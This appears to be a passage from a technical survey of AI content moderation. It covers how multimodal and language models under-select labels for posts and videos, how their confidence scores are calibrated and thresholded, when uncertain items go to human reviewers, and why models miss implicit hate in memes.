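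The stronger models did much better. GPT-4.1's precision and recall were both about 86%, and it selected almost exactly the right number of options on average. Grok 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku selected slightly too many. People without expertise in the subjects also selected too few, by 0.6 options per question, so under-selection isn't unique to language models.

Competition between options doesn't seem to be the main cause of the shortfall. Asking about each option separately should remove that competition, but when Xu and colleagues tried this with three models, the shortfall grew from 0.25 options per question to 0.64. Telling the models how many answers were correct cut the shortfall to 0.08 and raised the share of questions answered exactly right from 33% to 54%. This suggests that the models often ranked the next-best options reasonably well but stopped selecting too soon. A moderator can't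 give a model this number, because nobody knows in advance how many rules a post breaks.

Ma and colleagues also asked separately whether each label was "reasonable" for a text. Compared with a free list, this raised the 70B model's F1 on GoEmotions from 0.39 to 0.43 but lowered it on the moral dataset from 0.59 to 0.51. The 8B model did worse on both. With separate questions, the 8B model, at least, seems to have put too much probability on wrong labels. For each text, Ma and colleagues added up the gaps between the model's probability for each label and the share of annotators who chose it. This total averaged 3.2 per text on GoEmotions. Rejecting every label would have produced a much smaller total, since about two-thirds of the texts had one label or none.

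Asking about each label separately made one set of models assign labels less often and apparently made another model assign them too often. The wording of the question may matter more than the separation, since "reasonable" is an easy standard to meet. Competition between labels probably doesn't fully explain the missed labels either. When Kmainasi and colleagues asked only whether a meme was hateful, Gemini-3.5-flash still missed 90% of the hateful ones.

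### Violations that occur together

The closest test to everyday moderation is in *GMP*, a benchmark of English text by Dong, She and colleagues (2026). One part has 1,400 texts, of which 980 break at least one of 12 rules. Of those 980 texts, 81% break two or more rules, and together they have 1,904 labels, or nearly two each. Models are prompted to give a free list of violations and are told that a text may violate "zero, one, or many" policies.

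To get enough combinations, Dong, She and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 merge some short texts on related topics into longer ones. Three other models (DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o) then labelled everything, and human experts decided the cases where all three disagreed.

The main measure is coverage, the share of a text's correct labels that the model found, averaged over the unsafe texts.

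| Model | Coverage | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | "Safety accuracy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 86% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 97% |
| GLM-4.5 | 85% | 0.83 | 0.58 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82% | 0.78 | 0.55 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81% | 0.83 | 0.58 | 95% |
| GLM-4.5, thinking | 79% | 0.78 | 0.52 | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 96% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75% | 0.77 | 0.52 | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 64% | 0.72 | 0.49 | 95% |
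| DeepSeek-v3.1, thinking | 63% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 94% |

Dong, She and colleagues define safety accuracy, the last column, as the share of the 420 safe texts that a model left unflagged. But the figures they give to four decimals don't match any whole number of texts out of 420. They do match whole numbers out of 1,400, so the column is probably the accuracy of the safe-or-unsafe decision over all 1,400 texts. If so, Kimi K2 made at most about 77 errors in that decision and flagged at least 92% of the unsafe texts, though it found only 64% of their labels.

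Whether that counts as conservative prediction depends on how many wrong labels the models added. If coverage is treated as an estimate of recall over all labels, micro F1 implies a precision of about 80% for both DeepSeek-v3.1 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek would then have added about one and a half wrong labels for every label it missed, while Kimi would have missed two or three labels for every wrong one it added. Neither ratio is close to Qwen3-VL's on extremist videos.

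Dong, She and colleagues take the gap between micro and macro F1 as evidence that models overlook rare harms, such as drug abuse (34 texts) and discrimination over disability (40). They may be right, but they report no recall for individual labels, and assigning rare labels too often would also lower macro F1.

Switching on extended reasoning ("thinking" mode) cut DeepSeek's coverage by 23 percentage points and GLM's by six. Part of DeepSeek's drop may come from how the test was made, because DeepSeek-v3.1 helped write the labels and its answers in thinking mode may match its earlier judgments less closely. GLM had no part in the labelling, so its smaller drop is better evidence that extended reasoning lowers coverage. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of them with three labels, barely changed average coverage across six models. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that examples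 had a strong effect on Llama 3, but they used ten examples instead of two.

#### Labels that are hard to defend

Some of the labels that models "missed" are questionable. One text in the benchmark says that white Americans don't just breed and fight pit bulls to make money for drugs. The official labels are race and drug abuse, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro all gave only race. The prompt defines drug abuse as encouraging, glorifying or giving instructions for drug use or trafficking, and the text does none of these. The models' answers seem to fit the definition better than the annotators' labels do.

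The definition of the most common label, "insult", causes a bigger problem. It covers insults "without targeting protected traits", so a model that applied it literally would leave out "insult" whenever a text attacked someone's race or disability. Yet one of the two worked examples assigns both "insult" and "disability" to the same sentence. "Insult" makes up 575 of the 1,904 labels, so this ambiguity could explain a sizeable share of the missed labels.

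A model may also swap one label for another. For an antisemitic joke with sexual content, the official labels are religion and gender, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 labeled it religion and sexual content.

### "Only the most relevant categories"

The prompt that Yang and colleagues used for video can itself cause missing labels, because the six true/false fields are followed by an instruction to answer true "ONLY for the most relevant categories found in the video".

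The models were scored on a slightly different task. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test set, defines each flag as showing whether the video violates that particular policy. A video of an armed robbery violates the policies on violence and on illegal activities, and the test counts both. A model that judged the robbery to be mainly about theft, and followed the "most relevant" instruction literally, would lose a point for leaving out violence.

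The published counts show that leaving out second and third labels can explain only some of Qwen3-VL-235B's missed labels. The 650 harmful videos have 840 labels, so a model that gave each video exactly one correct label would miss 190. Qwen3-VL-235B missed 389, so at least about 200 harmful videos received no correct label. Its F1 of 80.3 for separating harmful videos from harmless ones also implies that it gave no label to between 105 and 215 harmful videos, depending on how many harmless ones it flagged.

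The line could still have caused more missed labels than this suggests. "ONLY", in capitals, may make a model more reluctant to answer true even for the main category. The line could also have caused especially many misses for extremism. The test set has 166 videos with more than one label, so in principle Qwen3-VL could have reported another category and left out extremism in all 102 of the extremist videos it missed.

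No one appears to have published a test of these models without the line. The experiment would be easy because Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 are open models. An operator could run the same videos with the original line, then with an instruction to answer true for every category that applies, and compare precision and recall for each label. If recall on extremism rose sharply while false alarms barely increased, the low figure would mostly reflect the prompt. It would also be useful to change the order of the categories, because extremism is always last. Chen and colleagues warn that models may give disproportionate attention to policies late in a prompt, which would favor extremism, but the models also answer for extremism only after answering for five other categories.

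Even after training, models still have difficulty with videos that have several labels. Yang and colleagues scored some trained models on only the videos with two or more labels. SafeWatch-8B, the moderation model that Chen and colleagues built for this dataset, had an F1 of 92.9 for recognising these videos as harmful. The subset contains no harmless videos, so false alarms were impossible, and an F1 of 92.9 means the model flagged 87% of the videos. But its Jaccard index was only 56, compared with 71 on the full test set. A 7B model that Yang and colleagues trained with a fixed reward flagged 99% of the same videos and had a Jaccard index of 63.

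### Extremist videos and the violence label

Qwen3-VL missed 102 extremist videos and wrongly called 118 videos violent. It is tempting to connect the two and conclude that the model files extremism under violence. The totals allow this but don't show it, because they don't say which videos the errors fell on. At least four things could have happened:

- A video was extremist and violent, and the model reported only the violence. This adds a missed label but no false alarm.
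- A video was extremist but not violent, such as a recruitment speech, and the model called it violent. This adds one of each.
- An extremist video received no label, or an unrelated one.
- The false alarms for violence came from other material, such as news footage or film scenes, and had nothing to do with extremism.

Yang and colleagues report that violence and extremism often occur together in the test set, which makes the first case plausible. They also describe three videos that the 7B model trained with a fixed reward got wrong in different ways. It labelled an armed robbery as illegal but not violent. It labelled the abuse of a dog in an elevator as violence when the correct category was abuse. It treated a military knife-training video, whose correct labels were violence and extremism, as routine training with nothing harmful or extremist in it. Yang and colleagues chose these videos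 to show where their own method does better, so they don't show how common each failure is.

A table of the model's answers for the 129 extremist videos would show why it missed some of them. The table would need to separate videos labelled only as extremist from those also labelled violent, and count how often the model marked each group as violent, as something else or as harmless. The results could then be compared with those for harmless videos. If the model called 60% of the missed extremist-only videos violent but only 15% of the harmless ones, it would be detecting something harmful but giving it the wrong label. If the two rates were similar, it wouldn't be recognising extremism at all.

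The labels may make this boundary less clear. Chen and colleagues had several multimodal models propose labels and discuss them until they agreed. The knife-training video is labelled extremist because it may incite violence, but other annotators could reasonably have applied only the "violence" label.

### Scoring all the labels in one pass

Another approach is to have the model score labels instead of writing label sets as text. *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) adds up to 500 special tokens to a model's vocabulary and assigns one to each label in the prompt. The model reads the item, which may include images or video frames, and a description of each label, then calculates a single set of probabilities over the special tokens. For a task with one correct label, it returns the most likely token. During training, the assignment of tokens to labels changes from example to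 example, so the model has to use the descriptions and can't memorise which token stands for which label.

Dai and colleagues cite the finding that when a model generates a list of labels, it suppresses all but one at each step. They instead train the model to spread its probability over all the labels that apply, then select every label whose probability is high enough. Because the model doesn't generate a list, it can't end one too early, and earlier labels can't influence later ones.

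But the labels still share a total of 100%. For a video that clearly breaks three rules, the ideal output gives each label about 33%. A video that breaks only one rule could produce the same numbers if the model can't distinguish between three possible rules. A threshold of 30% would select all three labels in both cases, and a threshold of 50% would select none. The 100% for a harmless video also has to go somewhere, presumably to an extra label for "none". Dai and colleagues don't explain how they construct the training targets or choose the final labels, and they report accuracy only for tasks with a single correct label.

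This kind of readout works badly without special training. Xu and colleagues tried it on the seven smallest models in their comparison, selecting every option whose probability at the first step passed a threshold tuned for each model. Recall was between 31% and 53%, although small models might have done poorly in any format.

The older alternative gives each label its own probability between 0 and 1, and these probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Ma and colleagues trained BERT, a much smaller text model from 2018, this way. It reached an F1 of 0.64 on GoEmotions and 0.82 on the moral dataset, compared with 0.58 and 0.69 for a fine-tuned Llama 3 that wrote its labels as a list. BERT needs labelled examples and retraining whenever the labels change, whereas an operator can give a multimodal model a new policy by editing the prompt.

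## Confidence scores, calibration and decision thresholds

When a model answers true or false for a label, it also gives each answer a probability. An operator who can read those probabilities can turn them into a score, choose a threshold and flag every item that scores above it, instead of accepting the model's written answer. Lowering the threshold is an easy way to find more hateful posts if the missed ones score just under it, but not if they score close to zero.

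### Reading a score for each label

Suppose a model has reached the "hate" field of its answer. It gives "true" a probability of 0.27, "false" 0.63, and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens, such as a line break. The score uses only the two real answers:

score = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false))

Here that is 0.27 / 0.90 = 0.30. To get a score for every label, Yang and colleagues let the model write its whole answer once. Then, for each label, they feed back everything the model wrote before that label's "true" or "false" and read the probabilities of the next token. This gives a score even for labels the model answered "false". If several tokens can stand for the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", their probabilities must be added first, as in *Auditing the Judge* (2026). The written answer is much less precise than the score, because posts scored 0.45 and 0.001 both come out as "false".

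The position in the output where probabilities are read also matters. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, describes an attempt to make a model answer with a single letter. At that position, the most probable alternatives to the letter it wrote were punctuation and word fragments. The other verdict letters each had a probability below one in ten billion, so comparing the letters' probabilities would have revealed very little about the model's uncertainty.

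Some commercial services restrict access to token scores. One returns only the 20 most likely tokens, and Hu could get no answer probabilities from gpt-5.4-mini. Users can instead ask the model to rate its confidence. In Hu's tests on text, confidence stated on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than token scores for all six general-purpose models, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found a larger gap when they allowed false alarms on only 1% of safe texts. At that limit, QwQ-32B, answering without reasoning, caught 31% of the unsafe texts using token scores and 10% using stated confidence. Models tend to state only a few round values, which leaves few possible thresholds.

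### What calibration measures

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the label is right. Of the posts scored 0.3 for hate, 30% should be hateful. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts decisions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

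Suppose a model makes 60 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and makes 40 with 65% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.15 in the first bin and matches it in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Studies usually compute ECE from the model's confidence in the answer it chose, so a hate score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "not hateful".

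The first broad audit covered guard models, which are text models that check users' prompts to a chatbot and its replies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14% to 29% on prompts and from 11% to 28% on replies. Several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

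Newer measurements show the same overconfidence. Across the general-purpose models that Hu tested in 2026, average confidence was 94% and average accuracy was 74%. ECE ranged from 0.13 to 0.37. Four guard models were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.21 for the general-purpose models. But two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 35% and 50% of the harmful items, respectively.

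All of these figures are for text. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested image posts indirectly in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. The two models they tested, Jev and Laya, return a choice or a probability without generating text. Neither accepts images, so Mazzoni and Failla replaced the pictures in Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky benchmark with machine-written captions. Jev's ECE was 3% on those posts and 33% on HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled offensive or normal. A low ECE on one dataset is therefore poor evidence that the same model's scores are reliable on another.

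### Calibrated scores can still miss most of the hate

If 40 posts all score 0.3 for hate and 12 of them are hateful, the scores are perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 0.5 still flags none of the 40 and misses all 12 hateful posts.

In real models too, better calibration does not always come with fewer missed labels. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, at 0.127, but the highest miss rate, at 54%. Its ECE was 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on benign ones. When Mazzoni and Failla added five similar past decisions to each request, Jev's calibration on the Bluesky posts worsened, with ECE rising from 3% to 7%, but its recall rose from 66% to 82% and its precision stayed at 78%.

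### Choosing the threshold from the costs

Whether it is a mistake to leave those 40 posts up depends on what each kind of error costs. Call the cost of a false alarm c_FP and the cost of a miss c_FN, and let p be a post's calibrated score. If the operator flags the post, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If the operator leaves it up, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

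which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17. The operator then flags all 40 posts, which produces 28 false alarms. Leaving them up would have produced 12 misses, which are as bad as 60 false alarms. The relative harm of the two errors can differ between labels, so each label can have its own threshold.

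The rule needs scores that are calibrated for the platform's own mix of posts. Test sets often contain far more harmful material than a platform does, and about half of Hu's items are harmful. Suppose an operator calibrates a model on data like that and then uses it where 2.7% of posts are unsafe, as in the random Bluesky sample. The odds that any given post is harmful shrink by a factor of 36. A score of 0.3 then corresponds to a real probability of about 1.2%, and the 1/6 rule means flagging only posts that score above 0.88. (This assumes that harmful posts in the test set resemble harmful posts on the platform, and likewise for harmless ones.)

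A strict threshold can be the right choice when harm is rare. Hu compares models by a weighted error that combines their two error rates with the share of harmful content and the relative severity of a miss. When 1% of content is harmful and a miss counts as much as five false alarms, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. But its errors per 1,000 posts are equivalent to 124 false alarms, while flagging nothing would be equivalent to only 50, so even this model flags too readily at that prevalence.

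### Corrections that keep or change decisions

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of the score, log(s / (1 − s)), by a constant T that the operator fits on labelled examples. A score of exactly 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it doesn't move. A T above 1 pulls all other scores towards 0.5, but none cross it, so decisions at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. For the six general-purpose models, Hu fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, which cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions.

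At other thresholds, temperature scaling can make a large difference. OLMo's temperature was 2.7, which turns a raw score of 0.02 into 0.19, enough to pass a threshold of 1/6. A threshold of 1/6 after scaling corresponds to a raw score of 0.013 for OLMo and about 0.00005 for Gemma-2-9B, whose temperature was 6.2. An operator who applied the cost rule directly to these models' raw scores would set the threshold far too high. These values are rough, since one constant may not fit very low scores well, but they suggest that the useful raw-score thresholds for an overconfident model can be well below 0.1.

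Temperature scaling treats both answers alike, so it can't correct a lean towards "safe". Two other methods can, and both may change decisions made at a threshold of 0.5. One of them, contextual calibration, runs the model on an empty input, such as a single space, and divides each answer's probability for a real post by its probability for the empty one. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 2 a space, it answered "safe" with 98.9% probability. The correction in effect lowers the threshold on the model's original probability of "unsafe" from 0.5 to 0.011, so the model flags more prompts. Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave the space only a 29.4% probability of being safe, so its threshold would rise to 0.71 and it would flag fewer.

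Batch calibration replaces the empty input with the average over a batch of unlabelled posts, so the threshold becomes the batch's average score. This is reasonable if about half the posts are harmful. On a platform where nearly everything is harmless, the average score may be tiny, and the method may flag many harmless posts that score slightly above it. It fails in the opposite direction on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues found that batch calibration raised the ECE of the guard model WildGuard on this dataset from 4% to 25%.

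In the same study, contextual calibration lowered average ECE on users' prompts for five of six guard models but raised WildGuard's from 14% to 24%. On chatbot replies, it worsened calibration for seven of nine models. None of the methods tested fixed calibration across all models and datasets.

The format of the question can also bias a model towards one answer. Hu's prompt offered "flag" as option A and "do not flag" as option B. When Hu swapped the letters on a test of moral judgement, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2% and its false positive rate rose from 3% to 73%. A threshold or correction fitted to one prompt may be useless after a small edit to that prompt.

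These corrections can help diagnose low recall. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) recommends fitting an offset on a small unlabelled set whenever a model gives nearly every item the same label. If the predictions become accurate, the model could already separate the classes, but its scores were shifted toward one label. If they don't, moving the threshold won't help much.

Laya is an example of the second case. When Mazzoni and Failla had it choose between "offensive" and "not offensive" on HateXplain, it had 72% precision and 6% recall. When they instead asked for a probability and flagged everything above 0.5, recall rose to 70%, but Laya also flagged about 54% of the normal posts. Asking for a probability made Laya less cautious, but it still distinguished poorly between offensive and normal posts. Its probabilities ranked an offensive post above a normal one only 60% of the time,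 where guessing would give 50%.

### A threshold sweep on harmful video

Yang and colleagues tried different thresholds on two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small multimodal model. They had lightly fine-tuned the first with one pass through about 11,000 labelled videos, and had given the second further training by reinforcement learning, with a fixed reward that penalised misses and false alarms equally. The results below pool all six labels. The percentages match whole numbers out of 825 correct labels, so the counts calculated from them are very probably right.

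| Threshold | Lightly fine-tuned: precision / recall | Correct flags / false alarms | Fixed reward: precision / recall | Correct flags / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80.3% / 28.6% | 236 / 58 | 72.4% / 73.6% | 607 / 231 |
| 0.7 | 79.1% / 30.7% | 253 / 67 | 72.3% / 73.6% | 607 / 232 |
| 0.5 | 78.8% / 32.5% | 268 / 72 | 72.3% / 73.6% | 607 / 232 |
| 0.3 | 77.3% / 33.5% | 276 / 81 | 72.3% / 73.6% | 607 / 232 |
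| 0.1 | 75.8% / 36.4% | 300 / 96 | 72.3% / 73.6% | 607 / 233 |

Moving the decision threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 made almost no difference for the model trained with a fixed reward, because only two of its several thousand scores, both for wrong labels, lay in that range.

The lightly fine-tuned model had 102 scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 found 64 more correct labels and added 38 false alarms, which is a good trade-off, but it still missed 525 of the 825 correct labels because they scored below 0.1.

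The sweep by Yang and colleagues shows that ordinary thresholds barely help, but it stopped at 0.1, and their figures suggest that they should have gone lower. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 gave the lightly fine-tuned model 39 more flags, of which 24 (62%) were correct, although their scores implied that at most 30% would be. At the low end, this model's scores are therefore far too low, and a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001 might well find many more correct labels before false alarms outnumber them.

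Using one threshold for all six labels is another limitation. In the zero-shot tests, large models flagged violence too often and extremism almost never, so a threshold that suits one label will probably be wrong for the other. Results pooled across labels would hide a large gain on extremism if violence got worse. Yang and colleagues also kept each model's original reasoning and earlier answers fixed, so if a lower threshold changed "violence" from false to true, the score for extremism still came from a text in which the model had answered "false" for violence.

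The sweep also excludes the untrained models that missed the most hate. A lower threshold could recover the extremist videos that Qwen3-VL-235B missed if they scored around 0.05, but probably not if they scored no higher than harmless videos. Because the model is open, an operator could read those scores. The operator would need to choose a threshold for each label on one set of labelled videos and measure the result on another, since Yang and colleagues' sweep used the test videos.

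### Reasoning before the verdict

One likely reason for scores so close to 0 or 1 is that the model writes its reasoning first. If the reasoning ends by calling the video harmless, it almost determines whether the next token is true or false. *Cherry-pick Override* argues that any verdict following a written explanation copies a decision the model has already written. A score of 0.001 may then mean only that "true" would contradict the previous sentence.

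*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested how reasoning affects accuracy and confidence when multimodal models, including two sizes of Qwen3-VL, answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made the answers more accurate, but it also made token probabilities less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches, but the model became steadily more confident in "3 inches" as its reasoning converged on that answer. The effect was stronger in a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason than in the ordinary version prompted to reason.

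Chegini and colleagues found similar behaviour in text moderation when they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to detect unsafe prompts and replies. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whereas many were between 0.3 and 0.7 without it. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of safe texts, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

Reasoning does not necessarily lower recall. The gap narrowed as Chegini and colleagues allowed more false alarms. At the default threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version found 77% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. An operator who can accept that many false alarms may do better with reasoning, because it raises overall accuracy. Reasoning does the most harm when operators need to set a threshold precisely.

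Reasoning may not be the only cause of the extreme scores in the video sweep. Both of Yang and colleagues' models had their reasoning in the context when the scores were read, but one had 102 scores in the middle range and the other had 2. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, which probably pushed the second model's scores further towards 0 and 1.

The simplest way to get more informative scores is to skip the reasoning. The operator supplies the start of the answer, up to where the verdict belongs, and reads the model's probabilities at that point. Another way is to average the scores from runs with and without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues found that the average matched or beat the better of the two, but they tested it on detecting false statements in chatbot answers, not on harmful content.

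A third option is to run the model several times and use the share of "true" answers as the score. If it answers "true" for hate in three of ten runs, the score is 0.3, and a threshold of 1/6 would flag the post. Welch and colleagues found that agreement between ten sampled answers remained a good predictor of whether an answer was correct when models reasoned. But ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, and they can't distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%. The method also seems worthwhile only for models that reason first. In Hu's tests, the general-purpose models answered directly, and for all six of them agreement between five answers was worse than token scores at identifying errors.

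### Sending uncertain posts to people

A score can also decide which posts a person should check. In Hu's simulation, reviewers take the half of the items on which a model is least confident, and the model decides the rest. Averaged across the six models, the error rate on the automated half was 15%, down from 26% on all items. The benefit depended on how well confidence tracked errors:

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the automated half | Share of all errors left in the automated half |
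|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 24% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 36% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 38% |

Referring a random half of the items would leave 50% of the errors, so referral helped every model. It helped least with OLMo, which missed the most harmful content and had the lowest ECE of the models Hu ranked. Temperature scaling can't improve these results, because it doesn't change the order of the items.

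Mazzoni and Failla instead let the model decide whenever its stated confidence was at least 0.8. When the request included similar past decisions, Jev was 87% accurate on all the Bluesky posts and 94% accurate on the 72% that met this threshold. About seven in ten of its errors were in the remaining 28%, which people would review. Laya reached the threshold on only 19% of posts and was 63% accurate on those, slightly lower than its accuracy overall, so its confidence was no use in deciding what to automate.

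A large platform cannot review a quarter or a half of all posts, so the choice of posts matters, and the cost rule can guide it. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 5 and a review costs 0.25, and reviewers are always right. If p is the calibrated probability that a post is hateful, review has a lower expected cost than leaving the post up when 5p > 0.25, and a lower expected cost than flagging it automatically when 1 − p > 0.25. The operator should therefore refer posts with calibrated scores between 0.05 and 0.75. Sending the least-confident posts, as in Hu's simulation, selects a band centred on 0.5. If misses have a high cost, the band should extend much further towards zero, where most of the hate missed by a conservative model is found.

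Even a wide review band catches few errors if the model scores most of its mistakes near 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the video model that Yang and colleagues trained with a fixed reward made 450 errors, including 218 missed labels. If reviewers had checked every label it scored between 0.1 and 0.9, they would have checked two labels and corrected one.

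## Implicit hate and how the label is defined

Implicit hate attacks a protected group through hints, stereotypes or jokes, without open slurs or threats. A model can read all the text in such a post, recognise everyone in the picture and still judge the post harmless. Its hate score may then be close to zero, in which case lowering the threshold won't help. Whether the model is wrong depends on how the operator defines "hateful", and human annotators don't always agree on what counts as hateful.

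### Memes read correctly and taken for jokes

Kmainasi and colleagues examined hateful Arabic memes that Gemini-2.5-pro missed when they asked it to reason in Arabic. The model recognized the meme templates and read the dialects correctly, but it mistook implicit sectarian, religious and misogynistic attacks for humor or satire and labeled the memes "not hateful". Its false alarms were offensive jokes that the annotators had judged not to be hateful, so both kinds of error involved confusing rude jokes with attacks on a group.

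Kmainasi and colleagues don't count how often this happened, but the totals from their two tasks, deciding whether content is hateful and naming content types, are consistent with it.

| | Called hateful | Labelled "mocking" | Labelled "humor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 337 | 211 | 332 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 197 | 465 | 728 |
| GPT-5 | 112 | 164 | 878 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 39 | 120 | 885 |

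The annotators used "humor" only for non-hateful memes, but the models used it much more freely. GPT-5 left 122 memes without the "humor" label, so it must have given it to at least 215 of the 337 hateful ones. Gemini-3.5-flash must have given it to at least 222 of them.

Gemini-2.5-pro labeled 465 memes "mocking", one of the hateful types, but labeled only 197 hateful when asked directly. It therefore labeled at least 268 memes "mocking" in one task and "not hateful" in the other. Gemini may have used "mocking" in its everyday sense, and the annotators didn't consider most of those memes hateful either. Still, the model evidently detected ridicule in many memes that it didn't classify as hateful.

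Chowdhury and colleagues describe similar errors by older models on English memes. One meme shows a distressed immigrant family with the words "family trip in Mexico". Qwen2-7B correctly described a border agent with a group of people, probably immigrants, but called the text humorous or ironic and the meme non-hateful. Every model also labeled a meme mocking a child with cancer as non-hateful. The prompt may have contributed to this error. The dataset's definition of hate covers attacks based on disease, but the prompt didn't define "hateful", and its only sample answer was "non-hateful".

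These written justifications are weak evidence of why a model chose a label. In this test the models gave the label before the justification, so the justification can't have influenced the label. GPT-4o-mini correctly labeled one racist meme hateful, but it gave a harmless phrase as the reason and didn't mention the hateful one. LLaVA-7B justified another correct answer with a phrase that wasn't in the meme, so some of the older models' problems are with reading.

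### Whether longer reasoning makes a model cautious

If models often describe a meme as a joke before answering, longer reasoning might give them more chances to classify it as harmless. Consistent with this, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B had much lower recall on the Arabic memes than the Instruct version (0.08 against 0.32).

The Thinking version was apparently both more reluctant than the Instruct version to label memes hateful and worse at telling hateful memes from harmless ones, so caution alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Under the standard signal detection formulas, its criterion was 1.7 against 1.1 for the Instruct version, and its sensitivity was 0.6 against 1.3. Yet its macro F1 for naming the type of content was slightly higher, at 0.191 against 0.176. That score includes humor and sarcasm, so the gain may not have come from recognising attacks.

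The two versions also had different training, so comparing a single model with and without a written rationale is a better test. That comparison gave a different result. GPT-5's macro F1 on the hateful-or-not question was 0.628 without a rationale, 0.642 with one in English and 0.647 with one in Arabic.

Studies that train models to reason suggest that what the reasoning covers matters more than whether the model reasons at all. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Qwen2.5-VL models on hateful memes. Models that explained first did worse than models trained to give the label directly, partly because the explanations often missed the group under attack or the rule that the meme broke. Mei and colleagues then trained a model first on a policy manual that described targets and types of attack, and then with reinforcement learning on those categories. This explain-first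 model beat the direct ones. The study measured F1, so its results don't show whether the earlier errors were mostly hateful memes that the models missed.

*MemeGuard*, the model in *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025), was also trained to reason about why memes are harmful. It gained recall without losing precision, and its F1 was 4.1 points higher than the same base model's after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Reasoning about the right target and type of attack can evidently make a model less likely to miss hate.

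### Rude tone and intolerant content

With a single "hateful" label, a model has to judge tone and content together. To separate them, Herrmann and colleagues had three annotators label each of 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset for both incivility and intolerance. Incivility covers a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone. Intolerance covers content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, calls for segregation, and stereotypes that disqualify a group.

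Half of the memes were civil and tolerant, 31% were uncivil and intolerant, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were civil but intolerant. The civil ones made up about one in six intolerant memes, and a model that relies on rude language to detect intolerance would miss them.

Herrmann and colleagues then fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on the dataset's original hateful label and another on the two new labels. They gave GPT-5.1 only instructions.

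| Model | Label | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, fine-tuned | Hateful | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6, fine-tuned | Intolerant | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | Hateful | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, fine-tuned | Intolerant | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1, zero-shot | Hateful | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1, zero-shot | Intolerant | 16% | 21% |

On the hateful label, LLaVA missed roughly 107 memes for every three it wrongly flagged, but it separated the two classes about as well as GPT-5.1 did. The signal detection estimate of this ability, d′, is 1.7 for GPT-5.1 and between 1.5 and 1.9 for LLaVA, depending on how the 1% was rounded. If the usual assumptions hold, the two models differed mainly in their threshold for labeling a meme hateful.

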